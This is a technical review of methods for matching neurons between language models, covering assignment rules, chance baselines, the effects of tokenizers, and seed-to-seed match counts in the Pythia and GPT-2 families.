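Li and colleagues also tried a global version of the one-to-one rule, which pairs every unit in one network with a different unit in the other to maximize the sum of the correlations. Most units, especially those with a close match, got the same partner as they did when each was simply paired with its most correlated unit. Where the two rules differed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six filters to represent faces where the other uses five, so the rule has to pair the sixth with an almost unrelated filter.

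The rule extends to networks of different sizes if neurons in the larger one may stay unmatched. In the example, the best assignment is s1–L1, s2–L4 and s3–L3, with a total correlation of 1.64. Neuron s2 is matched with its second-best partner because s3 would lose far more correlation without L3 than s2 does. An optimal assignment can also separate mutual nearest neighbours. Suppose neuron a has correlations of 0.50 with x and 0.48 with y, while neuron b has correlations of 0.47 with x and 0.05 with y. Neurons a and x are mutual nearest neighbours, but matching a with y and b with x gives a total of 0.95, compared with 0.55 for matching a with x and b with y.

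An optimal assignment always contains one pair for each neuron in the smaller model, so the number of pairs does not measure how much the models share. One can measure this by averaging the pairs' correlations or by counting the pairs whose correlation exceeds a cut-off.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, give up whole pairs altogether. They describe the comparison as a transport problem. Each of the $N_x$ neurons in one network is a warehouse with $1/N_x$ units of goods, and each of the $N_y$ neurons in the other can take $1/N_y$ units. A plan $P$ specifies how much goes from each warehouse to each destination. If $\mathcal{T}(N_x,N_y)$ is the set of plans that empty every warehouse and fill every destination, the soft matching correlation score is

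$$s_{\mathcal{T}}=\max_{P\in\mathcal{T}(N_x,N_y)}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\rho_{ij}$$

The soft matching distance uses the same plans. It is the square root of the smallest weighted sum of squared distances between the activations of neurons $i$ and $j$, where each weight is the amount the plan sends from $i$ to $j$. When activations are standardised as they are for correlation, both versions have the same best plan. For networks of equal size, the best plan is a one-to-one assignment. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses this method and finds the best plan with the network simplex algorithm, a standard solver for such problems.

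In the example, s1 has a third of the goods and L1 can take only a fifth, so the best plan splits s1's supply between L1 and L2. Neuron s3 fills L3, s2 fills L4, and what remains of their goods goes wherever there is room, mostly to L5. The soft score is 0.46, compared with an average correlation of 0.56 if each small neuron takes its best partner and 0.55 under the optimal assignment. The soft score is lower because L5 has to receive its full share although no neuron in the small model resembles it.

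Khosla and Williams consider it a virtue that soft matching gives a lower score when one network has neurons that the other lacks. In their example, networks $X$ and $Y$ have three neurons each, all unrelated, and network $Z$ has six neurons, one copy of each of theirs. The average best-partner correlation with $Z$ is 1 for both $X$ and $Y$, although $X$ and $Y$ have nothing in common. By this measure, a sufficiently wide network would look similar to everything. The soft matching score for $X$ and $Z$ is 0.5. The soft matching distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both close to a third can't be far from each other.

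The best-partner score is useful to someone who has labelled the neurons in $X$ and wants to carry the labels over to $Z$, because it shows whether every neuron in $X$ has a counterpart in $Z$. Soft matching is better for measuring how similar two whole networks are.

### When one model has more neurons

The table applies each rule to the example. For excess correlation, it assumes a baseline of 0.25.

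| Rule | Accepted pairs | Most pairs possible | Treatment of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best partner of each small neuron, at least 0.5 | s1–L1 | 3 | Neurons can go unused |
| Best partner of each large neuron, at least 0.5 | s1–L1, s1–L2 | 5 | Neurons can share a partner |
| Excess correlation of each small neuron above 0.5 | s1–L1 | 3 | Neurons can go unused |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=1$ | s1–L1, s3–L3 | 3 | At least two neurons stay unmatched |
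| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=2$ | s1–L1, s1–L2, s2–L3, s2–L4, s3–L3 | 6 | Up to two neurons can share a partner |
| Optimal one-to-one assignment | s1–L1, s2–L4, s3–L3 | 3 (always reached) | Exactly two neurons stay unmatched |
| Soft matching | None (score 0.46) | – | Every neuron gets an equal share |

A one-to-one rule can't produce more matches than the smaller model has neurons. Between Pythia-14M and Pythia-12B, that limits matches to at most 0.4% of the larger model's neurons, even if every neuron in the smaller model has a perfect counterpart. For 160M and 410M, the limit is 37.5%. The percentage of the larger model's neurons that are matched therefore depends on the difference in size as well as on how much the two models share, a problem that using the percentage of the smaller model's neurons avoids.

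A one-to-one rule also assumes that each neuron in the small model has at most one counterpart. This would be wrong if, for example, the large model had several narrower neurons in place of one broad one. Best-partner rules that start from the large model allow several counterparts, as does a larger $k$, but both also accept near-duplicates as separate matches.

When the two models differ in depth, a matching method also has to specify which layers to search. Li et al. compared units only within the same layer, which makes sense for networks with identical layers. Dravid et al. and Gurnee et al. searched every layer of the other model. This avoids guessing which layers correspond, but it gives each neuron many more candidates, and so more chances of a spurious best partner.

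### How many pairs would match by chance

Being best in both directions sounds like a demanding test, but random numbers often pass it. Suppose that every entry in the table of correlations is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. A pair is mutual when its entry is the highest in both its row and its column. These contain $N_A+N_B-1$ entries in all, and each is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is $1/(N_A+N_B-1)$. There are $N_A N_B$ pairs, which gives an expected number of

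$$\frac{N_A N_B}{N_A+N_B-1}$$

A random table with three rows and five columns would have about 2.1 mutual pairs on average, and the example has two. For two models of equal size, the formula predicts that chance alone would pair about half of their neurons. If one model is much larger, chance would pair nearly every neuron in the smaller one. For Pythia-14M and Pythia-12B, the formula gives 3,059 pairs out of a possible 3,072. By this estimate, finding that nearly every neuron in the small model had a mutual partner in the large one would not be evidence that the models share anything.

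Dravid and colleagues measured the chance level directly by shuffling one model's token positions, which left only about 20 to 100 mutual pairs. They used three different shuffles for each pair of models, and the number of mutual pairs did not grow steadily with model size. The models they compared have about 40,000 to 2 million neurons each, so the formula predicts between 20,000 and a million pairs.

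The formula fails so badly because it assumes independent correlations. The shuffle removes the relationship between the two models' activations but preserves the correlations among neurons within each model. If two neurons in model $B$ have nearly identical activations, their chance correlations with any neuron in model $A$ will also be nearly identical. In the extreme case, each neuron has a fixed positive number, and the correlation between a neuron in $A$ and a neuron in $B$ is the product of their numbers. Every neuron in $A$ then has the same best partner, the neuron in $B$ with the largest number. That neuron has only one best partner in $A$, so there is exactly one mutual pair, no matter how many neurons the models have.

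Real tables presumably lie between this case and full independence. Neurons that are the nearest neighbour of very many others are called hubs, and they are common in data with many dimensions. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains how they arise. In many dimensions, distances between points become almost equal, so a point slightly nearer the centre of the data can be the nearest neighbour of many others while still being far from all of them. *GICDM* (2026), which deals with hubs in the evaluation of image generators, describes how hubs come with many points that are nobody's nearest neighbour and with highly asymmetric neighbour relations. A mutual rule filters out asymmetric pairs, so a few strong hubs would leave few mutual pairs.

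Having many dimensions isn't enough to produce hubs, though. *GICDM* shows that points spread evenly over a sphere have no hubs, because no point is more central than another. Correlation puts every neuron on a sphere by first giving them all the same mean and spread. Hubs would therefore require the neurons to be spread unevenly over the sphere, with many crowded around a few shared patterns of activation. Such crowding is plausible within one model and is a likely reason for the low counts, but Dravid and colleagues did not test it.

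A simple way to check whether hubs are responsible for the low counts is to measure the share of neurons in one model that are the best partner of at least one neuron in the other. *Combinatorial geometry of neural codes, neural data analysis, and neural networks* (2022) proves that in a large square table of independent random entries, about 63% of the columns contain the lowest value of some row. By symmetry, the same is true of the highest value. So if correlations after the shuffle were independent, the share would be about 63% for two equally large models. If hubs are responsible, the actual share should be far smaller.

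The chance level has to be measured on the models and text being studied, because it can't be calculated from the neuron counts alone.

Dravid and colleagues also tested untrained networks, whose weights are still random. They found few matches and no systematic trend in either language or vision models. They give the exact numbers for pairs of Pythia seeds before the first training step, shown here next to the formula's prediction.

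| Size of both models | Neurons in each | Expected if correlations were independent | Mutual pairs before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 1,536 | 51 |
| 31M | 6,144 | 3,072 | 101 |
| 70M | 12,288 | 6,144 | 143 |
| 160M | 36,864 | 18,432 | 97 |
| 410M | 98,304 | 49,152 | 106 |

Match counts before training are about a tenth of those after training for the 14M models and about a fiftieth for the 410M models, so background matches are a bigger worry in the smallest models.

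The two tests rule out different explanations. Neurons in untrained networks reading the same text can still agree for reasons unrelated to learning. For example, whenever a passage opens with a common word such as "the", both networks receive the same input, and a random neuron in either one repeats its earlier response. Low counts for untrained networks show that design and random weights produce few matches by themselves. The shuffle keeps the trained neurons' activations, including the rare and large ones, and removes only the shared input. If few mutual pairs remain after the shuffle, these activation patterns rarely produce such pairs by coincidence.

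Both tests used pairs of models of about the same size. A comparison of Pythia-14M with Pythia-12B needs its own shuffled run, because the background may not stay as low when one model has 240 times as many candidate neurons as the other. The shuffle adds a modest amount of computation, since it requires a second round of correlations but can reuse the same activations.

### A match without a minimum correlation

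Another objection to mutual matching is that it sets no minimum correlation. It accepts a pair at 0.44 and rejects one at 0.79, and it would accept a pair at 0.05 if neither neuron had a better partner. This happens in the shuffled runs, where mutual matching accepted 20 to 100 pairs that were correlated only by chance.

Dravid and colleagues tested whether their results depend on how strict the rule is by repeating the matching with larger values of $k$, for Pythia with OPT and for a pair of vision families. More pairs necessarily passed, but the rate at which the number of pairs grew with model size stayed within a narrow range. This is good evidence that the growth isn't an artefact of $k=1$. The test doesn't answer the objection, because a larger $k$ loosens the rule and still sets no minimum correlation.

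Their theory treats mutual matching as a filter for neurons in which one shared feature is stronger than everything else the neuron responds to. When this holds for both neurons in a pair, their model of signal and interference predicts a correlation above 0.5. The matching rule doesn't require a correlation that high, so it can accept pairs that don't meet the theory's condition. They also ran the rule on simulated networks in which they had set the strength of each feature, and the number of matches grew at the predicted rate. But they set the height of each predicted curve to pass through the first simulated result, so the simulation supports the predicted rate of growth but doesn't show whether the rule accepts the right number of pairs.

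One can argue for setting no minimum correlation, because any fixed cut-off is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues admit of theirs, and can have different effects at different model sizes. If neurons in larger models respond more cleanly to single features, their correlations rise, and more pairs exceed 0.5 even if the smaller models already had the same features. Mutual matching depends only on the order of the correlations, so a general rise affects it less.

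The low background counts also partly answer the objection. If a trained pair of models has thousands of mutual matches and a shuffled pair has at most about a hundred, most of the matches aren't coincidences. But two neurons can correlate weakly for a real reason, such as both responding a little to line breaks, without being the same neuron in any useful sense. Shuffling the text removes these weak correlations along with the strong ones, so a low count after shuffling doesn't show that weak ones are rare among the original matches.

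The objection is therefore stronger against individual pairs than against total counts. Someone who wants to transfer a label from s3 to L3 should know that their correlation is only 0.44, and that s2 reaches 0.41 with L3. Researchers can easily report each pair's correlation and its lead over the next-best partner. They can also combine the rules by keeping only mutual pairs whose correlation exceeds a stated minimum. With a minimum of 0.5, only s1–L1 would remain in the example, and L2 would still be missing.

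## What a shared tokenizer contributes

Correlating two neurons involves multiplying their activations position by position, so position 500 has to be the same piece of text in both models. Models in one family meet this condition almost automatically because they share a tokenizer.

Most current open models use byte-pair encoding or something close to it, according to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026). To build the vocabulary, the developer starts with the 256 possible byte values, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, and adds that pair as a new token. After tens of thousands of repetitions, common words are single tokens, while rare words are still split into several. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, Llama 3's has 128,000 and Gemma 3's has 262,000.

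Which words a tokenizer treats as common depends on the text it was built from. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tokenizer built from the Pile, with the same vocabulary size as GPT-2's. Pythia uses this tokenizer, which encodes "hematopoietic" (blood-forming) as one token, where GPT-2 needs six. "Schwarzenegger" is one token in GPT-2 and five in Pythia. After a single "hematopoietic", every later word in a text sits five positions further along in GPT-2 than in Pythia. Multiplying the two models' activations position by position would then compare responses to different words, much as in the shuffled-input test, which left hardly any matches.

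### What to check within one family

The safest procedure is to tokenize the text once and give both models the same token IDs, though this doesn't prevent every error.

Some tokenizers add a marker at the start of every text. If only one model receives it, that model's positions are all off by one. If both receive it, the marker can produce matches by itself. Suppose passages are 512 tokens long, and two neurons each have an activation of 50 on the marker and unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1 everywhere else. Their correlation is 0.83, due entirely to the marker. This case is realistic, because Gurnee and colleagues counted neurons that activate on the marker. Recomputing the correlations without the first position shows which matches depend on it. Dravid and colleagues remove comparable extra tokens from their vision models, but don't specify how they treat start markers in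 language models.

Padding has a similar effect. To process texts of different lengths together, software often fills out the shorter ones with a dummy token. If 10% of positions are padding, and two unrelated neurons both have an activation of 3 there and noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 elsewhere, their correlation is 0.47. Leaving padding out of the calculation or using only full-length passages avoids this.

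Every Pythia model can take in up to 2,048 tokens at once, a limit called its context length. This limit can vary within other families. The larger Qwen2.5 models, for example, accept longer texts than the smaller ones, so passages used to compare them have to fit the shorter limit.

Models can share a tokenizer even if their listed vocabulary sizes differ. Most Pythia models list 50,304 entries, but the 6.9B model lists 50,432 and the 12B model 50,688. The extra entries are unused rows that round the table up to a size convenient for the hardware. The tokenizer itself can change between generations of a family. Llama 2 had 32,000 tokens, about a quarter as many as Llama 3.

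### Aligning models with different tokenizers

When the tokenizers differ, positions need to be lined up first. Dravid and colleagues do this through the bytes of the original text, in four steps:

1. Record which bytes each token covers. Suppose one model splits "tokenizers" into "token" and "izers", which cover bytes 1–5 and 6–10. The other splits it into "token", "izer" and "s", which cover bytes 1–5, 6–9 and 10.
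2. Keep only the boundaries that both models have. Here these are the start of the word, the point after "token" and the end of the word, which leaves two spans, "token" and "izers".
3. In each model, average every neuron's activations over the tokens in each span. The first model has one token in each span, so its activations don't change. The second model's activations on "izer" and "s" become one number.
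4. Correlate these averages, treating each span as one position.

If both models have the same tokenizer, every span is a single token and the procedure changes nothing.

Averaging activations over a span loses detail. GPT-2 and Pythia share no token boundary inside "Schwarzenegger", so Pythia's five tokens become one span. A Pythia neuron with activations of (0, 0, 0, 0, 10) on those tokens has an average of 2, as does one with (10, 0, 0, 0, 0) and one with 2 on every token. The first might respond to the complete name, the second to its beginning and the third to the whole passage, but averaging makes them indistinguishable on this name.

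Averaging can also weaken a perfect match. Suppose a neuron in each model has an activation of 10 on the last token of every surname and 0 elsewhere. GPT-2 has a single token for each surname, while Pythia has a single token for half of them and splits each of the others into five. After averaging, the Pythia neuron has an activation of 10 on half the surnames and 2 on the others, and the correlation falls from 1 to about 0.83.

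Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, keep only the last token's activation in each span, hoping it reflects the whole span. This would restore the surname neurons' correlation to 1. But a neuron that fires on the beginning of a name would appear inactive whenever the name has several tokens, so neither choice is better for every neuron.

They find the spans by comparing decoded text, which is less reliable than comparing bytes. *SharedSAE* (2026) extends their algorithm to four models and reports failures on Khmer, Hebrew and Lao text. Some tokens in these languages end in the middle of a character, and the partial character decodes to a placeholder symbol that matches nothing in the other models. Comparing byte boundaries avoids this problem because even these tokens end at a definite byte.

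Comparing token counts shows how much text the averaging affects. Black and colleagues ran both tokenizers on the Pile's validation set and got 383 million tokens with GPT-2's and 343 million with their own, which Pythia uses. An alignment can't have more shared spans than the shorter list has tokens, so aligning GPT-2 with Pythia removes at least 10% of GPT-2's token boundaries. The counts are almost equal for ordinary web pages, but the alignment removes at least 23% of GPT-2's boundaries in GitHub code and in PubMed Central's medical papers. Much of the difference in code comes from indentation, because the newer tokenizer has single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces.

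*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) avoids averaging by using only the positions where tokens end at the same byte in all of its source models. More than 99.8% of the boundaries shared by four of the models were also boundaries in a fifth. This is consistent with the 10% figure because it counts only boundaries that several tokenizers already share. Matching neurons only at shared boundaries would leave out the positions inside words where tokenizers split the text differently, along with any neurons that fire only there.

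### Four families, three tokenizers

Dravid and colleagues matched neurons between Pythia, OPT, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. Of these families, OPT and GPT-2 share a tokenizer. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that they used GPT-2's, although the released OPT models number the tokens differently and add a start marker. Pythia's vocabulary is the same size as GPT-2's, but only 36,938 of the 50,257 tokens (about 73.5%) are in both. Qwen2.5 has about 151,600 ordinary tokens, three times as many as GPT-2 or Pythia.

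The two-model runs pair Pythia with OPT, Pythia with GPT-2, and OPT with Qwen2.5, and the tokenizers differ in every pair. OPT and GPT-2 are the only two families that share a tokenizer. The three-model runs don't match them directly either, because these runs keep the neurons of a common model that have partners in both of the other models.

A shared tokenizer is convenient but not necessary for matching neurons. Pythia-160M has 2,672 matched neurons with the smallest GPT-2 model, which has the same number of neurons. Two Pythia-160M models trained from different seeds have 3,156. Changing the tokenizer, the training data and parts of the design together therefore lowered the count by only 15%.

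The two comparisons differ in too many ways to show that the tokenizer accounts for 15% or less, and averaging the activations may have hidden some matches by weakening their correlations. To estimate that loss, one could take the two Pythia seeds, average their activations over the spans that Pythia's tokenizer shares with GPT-2's, and count how many of the 3,156 matches remain. The models and their training would stay the same, so any change in the count would come from the alignment.

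### Matches that come from the tokens themselves

A shared tokenizer may also make matching too easy, because it gives both models the same arbitrary units. Pythia models of all sizes receive "Schwarzenegger" as the same five pieces. If a neuron in the 14M model and one in the 12B model both fire on one of those pieces, their correlation can be close to 1. But the input layer gives each piece its own vector, so an early neuron only has to respond to that vector. The match shows that both models detect the piece, but it is weak evidence that they share any concept.

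A shared tokenizer could affect many matches, since neurons that respond to a single token were the most common kind Gurnee and colleagues found. Some of these neurons are specific to how the tokenizer encodes a word. GPT-2's vocabulary often has four separate tokens for a common word, depending on whether it is capitalized and whether it has a leading space. Near-duplicate neurons can respond differently to these versions.

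*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compares language models' representations of scene descriptions with brain activity in people looking at the scenes. Counts of the tokens in each description gave a map of agreement across the brain much like the one from full language models. The method compares whole representations instead of individual neurons, so the result doesn't directly apply to neuron correlations, but it is a reason to include a token-only baseline.

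A match between token detectors is a real match, and the label "fires on this token" would carry over from the small model to the large one. But it is a mistake to treat the number of matches as a measure of shared concepts.

### Shuffling within each token

One way to measure the effect is to shuffle one model's activations at random among the occurrences of each token, using the same shuffle for all its neurons. For example, an activation from one occurrence of "bank" can move only to another occurrence of "bank". Each activation then still belongs to the right token but comes from a different context.

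Let $k_t$ be the token at position $t$, and let $\bar u(k)$ be neuron $u$'s average activation over all occurrences of token $k$. The correlation splits into two parts:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\bar u(k_t),\,\bar v(k_t)\bigr)}{\sigma_u\sigma_v} \;+\; \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \bigl(u_t-\bar u(k_t)\bigr)\bigl(v_t-\bar v(k_t)\bigr)}{\sigma_u\sigma_v}$$

The first part depends only on each neuron's average response to each token. The second depends on whether the two neurons respond more than usual to a token in the same contexts. The shuffle leaves the first part unchanged and reduces the second to zero on average, so the correlation that remains is the token part.

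The token part also has an upper limit that is quick to calculate. Gurnee and colleagues calculate the share of a neuron's variance explained by a yes-or-no label, such as "this token contains a digit". The same calculation works with token identity as the label. If token identity explains 36% of the variance in one neuron and 25% in the other, the token part can't exceed $\sqrt{0.36\times 0.25}=0.3$. A correlation of 0.8 between them would then have to come mostly from context.

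The table shows what would happen to four invented pairs of neurons. Both neurons in each pair fire at constant strength on the same positions, so every pair starts with a correlation of 1.

| Both neurons fire on | Correlation after the shuffle |
|---|---|
| Every "bank" | 1 |
| "bank" in texts about money, which is half its occurrences | 0.5 |
| All seven names of weekdays | 1 |
| Any token that follows a comma, if all tokens are equally likely to follow one | about 0 |

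A high surviving correlation is hard to interpret. The weekday neurons, for example, respond to a coherent concept, but token identity predicts their activations perfectly. A neuron for French text would also keep much of its correlation, since many tokens occur mostly in French. The surviving correlation is therefore the most that token identity could explain, and some of it may reflect meaning.

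The comma neurons show the opposite error. They also detect a token, but it is the previous one, so the shuffle makes them appear to depend on context in a more complex way than they do. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons of this kind. Shuffling only among positions that share both the current and the previous token would correct this.

Shuffling can't move the activation of a token that occurs only once, so all of the agreement on that token survives. With $n$ occurrences, about $1/n$ of the agreement due to context survives on average. A sample of 10 million tokens has an average of about 200 occurrences per entry in Pythia's vocabulary, but common tokens take up most of the sample and many others hardly appear. The test should therefore leave out tokens below some minimum count, especially when shuffling by pairs of tokens.

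A brief search found no study that ran this control on matched neurons. The shuffle in Dravid and colleagues' study mixes all positions, so it removes agreement about tokens and context at once.

### Changing the tokenizer

The within-token shuffle can't show whether a match depends on how the tokenizer splits text. Testing this requires comparing matches with and without a shared tokenizer. The same search found no controlled comparison of this kind.

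The 2,672 matches between Pythia and GPT-2 are partial evidence that neurons can match without a shared tokenizer. Most of these matches probably don't rest on fragments peculiar to one tokenizer, because a neuron that fires on one of Pythia's five pieces of "Schwarzenegger", for example, has no exact counterpart in GPT-2, which receives the name as a single token. But the 36,938 tokens that the two tokenizers share presumably include most common English words, and neurons that detect those words can match across the two families just as they do within one.

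The models in *TokSuite* (2025), which were built to isolate the effect of the tokenizer, could be used to test this. A token that appears in several vocabularies starts with the same vector in each of those models. This makes the comparison between tokenizers fairer, but it could also make the models' neurons more alike than they would be after independent training runs. The two models with a common tokenizer that serve as the comparison would therefore need to share their starting vectors too.

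Existing models offer rougher tests. OPT-125M and the smallest GPT-2 model have as many neurons as Pythia-160M and share a tokenizer with each other. Dravid and colleagues' study did not match this pair. If the two had far more matches with each other than Pythia-160M has with either, the shared tokenizer would be one possible reason. However, they differ in training data and in activation function, since OPT uses the ReLU and GPT-2 the GELU. OLMo, another family of open models, could provide a second check, because *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) reports that it uses the same tokenizer as GPT-NeoX-20B, and therefore as Pythia. The paper also reports that OLMo has many more barely trained tokens, which a comparison should leave out.

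## How many neurons match between models of the same size

The number of matches between two models of the same size that differ only in their random seed is the baseline for judging matches across sizes. If most neurons in Pythia-160M have no match in another Pythia-160M trained with a different seed, then a low match count between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M may have little to do with size. In fully trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, researchers have found matches between seeds for about 1% to about 17% of neurons. Most of this variation comes from differences in the matching rule and model size.

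### The 1 to 5% figure

Gurnee and colleagues reported that 1 to 5% of neurons are universal. They studied replications of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, each trained from five different seeds, and ran supporting experiments on Pythia-160M. They calculated correlations over 100 million tokens from the Pile's test set, cut into passages of 512 tokens, and excluded padding, start markers and line breaks so that none of these could produce a match by itself. They counted a neuron in one reference model as universal if its excess correlation, averaged over the other four models, was above 0.5.

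| Reference model | Layers | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 12 | 36,864 | about 1,534 | 4.16% |
| GPT2-medium | 24 | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 36,864 | about 464 | 1.26% |

The paper gives the share for GPT2-medium as 1.23%, but its count of 1,253 neurons works out to 1.27%. The difference is too small to affect the range of 1 to 5%. For the other two models, the paper gives only the shares, and the counts in the table were calculated from those shares.

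GPT2-small, the outlier, has more universal neurons than GPT2-medium, although it has only three-eighths as many neurons in total. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the number of universal neurons may fall as models grow. They cite *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills et al., 2023), which found that fewer neurons in larger models have a good description in plain language. But they leave the question open because they had only two sizes of GPT-2.

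The paper's own Pythia result is a problem for this explanation. Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT2-small, but its share of matching neurons is less than a third as high, so something other than size must account for the gap. Possible causes include the training text and dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training. The GPT-2 models were trained with dropout on a collection of web pages called OpenWebText, while the Pythia models were trained without dropout on the Pile. But GPT2-medium had the same training text and dropout as GPT2-small, and its share is as low as Pythia's. Neither size nor the training recipe explains all three results by itself, and three models are too few to separate their effects.

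Near-duplicate neurons may partly explain why GPT2-small has more universal neurons than the other two models. Gurnee and colleagues found that neighbouring neurons have more similar weights in GPT2-small than in the other two. Since the excess-correlation rule can accept every near-duplicate, some of GPT2-small's extra universal neurons could be extra copies of features that the other models also share. Counting one-to-one matches across the same five seeds would show how many.

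The agreement between GPT2-medium and Pythia-160M is less likely to result from the choice of threshold. The two models have almost identical distributions of best, baseline and excess correlation, so their shares of matching neurons should be close at other thresholds too.

### Partners lie at similar depth

Gurnee and colleagues also searched every layer of the other models for each neuron's best partner, then calculated how the partners of each reference layer's neurons were distributed across those layers. The partners were concentrated at a depth similar to that of the reference layer. If position made no difference, each of the 24 layers in GPT2-medium would hold about 4% of them.

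This pattern suggests that the correlations pick up something real, because the search had no information about layers. Spurious partners would tend to appear in any layer, or to cluster in the layers with the most hubs. The pattern also covers all the neurons in a layer, not only the 1.27% that count as universal, so many best partners below the threshold must also be at the right depth.

Showing that the best-correlated neurons are at similar depths is still much weaker than showing that they share a function. Early-layer neurons receive little information from other positions, so they might correlate best with other early-layer neurons simply because both depend heavily on the current token.

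Gurnee and colleagues propose comparing only adjacent layers in larger models to save computation. For two 24-layer models, comparing each layer only with the same layer in the other model and its immediate neighbours would leave 70 of the 576 layer pairs, or about 12% of the work. This is straightforward only when both models have the same number of layers.

### Two Pythia seeds at five sizes

Dravid and colleagues (2026) mostly compare models from different families, but they ran one experiment within Pythia to find out whether larger models have more matched neurons because they are larger or because they have seen more text. All Pythia models process about 2 million tokens per training step, so models of different sizes have seen the same amount of text at the same step. For each of five sizes, the team used mutual nearest neighbours to match neurons between two models trained from different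 seeds, at seven points in training. The table gives the number of matched neurons at the end of training, along with the share and the average per layer calculated from those counts.

| Size of both models | Neurons in each | Matched neurons | Share | Matches per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% | 86 |
| 31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% | 130 |
| 70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% | 256 |
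| 160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% | 263 |
| 410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% | 216 |

The largest model has 32 times as many neurons as the smallest but only 10 times as many matches, so the number of matches grows with size while the share of neurons that match falls. At least for this model family and matching rule, this contradicts the suggestion that larger models have fewer universal neurons, but it agrees with the lower share that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT2-medium. Background matches don't explain the falling share, which still drops from 15.2% at 14M to 5.2% at 410M after subtracting the counts for untrained models.

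The share of neurons that match declines unevenly. Between 31M and 70M, the number of neurons doubles and the number of matches nearly doubles, so the share barely changes. The three smallest models all have six layers, and among them the number of matches per layer rises with width. The 410M model has four times as many layers as the 70M model, and each is twice as wide, but it has slightly fewer matches per layer on average. This could mean that added depth contributes more new matches than added width does at these sizes. It could also be chance, since width and depth change together and there is only one count for each size. Dravid and colleagues fit a single power law to all five counts, using only the total number of neurons.

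Each count also comes from a single pair of seeds, so how much it would vary with another pair is unknown. The risk of an unusual pair is greatest at 410M. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the accuracy of all ten runs at each size on four tests and found only two outliers, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model. These were also the only runs with loss spikes (sudden jumps in prediction error during training). A random pair of the ten 410M runs has a 38% chance of including at least one of them.

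Repeating the count for all 45 pairs of ten seeds would take little compute. Computing the correlations for one pair of 410M models on 10 million tokens would take an A100 chip about ten minutes at full speed, so all 45 pairs would take under eight hours, plus the time to run the models. This would give a range for each size instead of a single count, and show whether the even share at 31M and 70M is real.

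### Why Pythia-160M has two baselines

The two studies found that 1.26% and 8.6% of neurons match between copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random seeds, or about 464 and 3,156 neurons. The figures differ mainly because the studies used different matching rules. The lower figure counts neurons whose excess correlation (their correlation minus a baseline) passes a threshold of 0.5. The higher figure counts mutual nearest neighbours, which need no minimum correlation. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.6 and a baseline of 0.25 can be mutual nearest neighbours, but their excess correlation of 0.35 is below the 0.5 threshold.

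In one respect, mutual matching is the stricter rule, because it leaves out near-duplicates that excess correlation would accept. The 464 universal neurons therefore aren't necessarily a subset of the 3,156 mutual matches. If they were, 2,692 of the mutual matches (85%) would have an excess correlation of 0.5 or less. The proportion is higher if some universal neurons have no mutual partner. This calculation ignores differences in the seeds and the text, but these would have to be very large to change the conclusion.

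The number of seeds also matters. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over four other models, while the Pythia counts use only one. The averaging probably has little effect on excess correlation, because a neuron's best correlation varied little between seeds in their data. Mutual matches should be less stable. If a neuron has several near-duplicates, it might be its partner's best match in one seed, while a duplicate is a slightly better match in another. Requiring a mutual partner in all four other seeds would therefore give a count below 3,156, possibly far below.

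The effects of other differences in method are harder to judge. Gurnee and colleagues dropped line breaks, which would hide any match between neurons that respond mainly to line breaks. They also used ten times as much text as Dravid and colleagues used for their main runs.

### How matches appear during training

Neither figure shows when the matches form. The seven checkpoints in the Pythia experiment run from the random starting weights to the final model:

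| Size | Step 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 51 | 254 | 194 | 513 | 491 | 505 | 517 |
| 31M | 101 | 630 | 704 | 784 | 790 | 770 | 778 |
| 70M | 143 | 417 | 1,072 | 1,394 | 1,498 | 1,512 | 1,535 |
| 160M | 97 | 5,192 | 2,905 | 3,186 | 3,226 | 3,173 | 3,156 |
| 410M | 106 | 9,770 | 3,787 | 5,154 | 5,125 | 5,195 | 5,178 |

The counts change little after step 25,000, when the models have trained on about 52 billion of the 300 billion tokens. In four of the five sizes, the final count is within 1% of the count at that step. In the 70M model, the count rises another 10%.

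Before that, the two largest model sizes behave differently from the rest. At step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, the two 410M models have 9,770 matched neurons, almost twice as many as they have at the end. By step 10,000 that number has fallen by 61%, and it then partly recovers. The number for the 160M models also peaks at step 1,000, then falls by 44%. More training can therefore make two models' neurons less alike even as they get better at predicting text.

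The models' outputs change in a similar way. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of five seeds at each of these five sizes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. Until about step 16, all the models give every token nearly the same probability. Between steps 16 and 256, the seeds rapidly become more alike, as they all learn to predict tokens by how common they are, largely ignoring context. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they move apart because each seed starts to use context in its own way. After that, they slowly become more alike, and this happens faster in larger models.

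Agreement on test answers follows a similar pattern. On two science tests, Van der Wal and colleagues found that agreement between models trained with different seeds peaked at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to its final level of about 0.5 by step 10,000.

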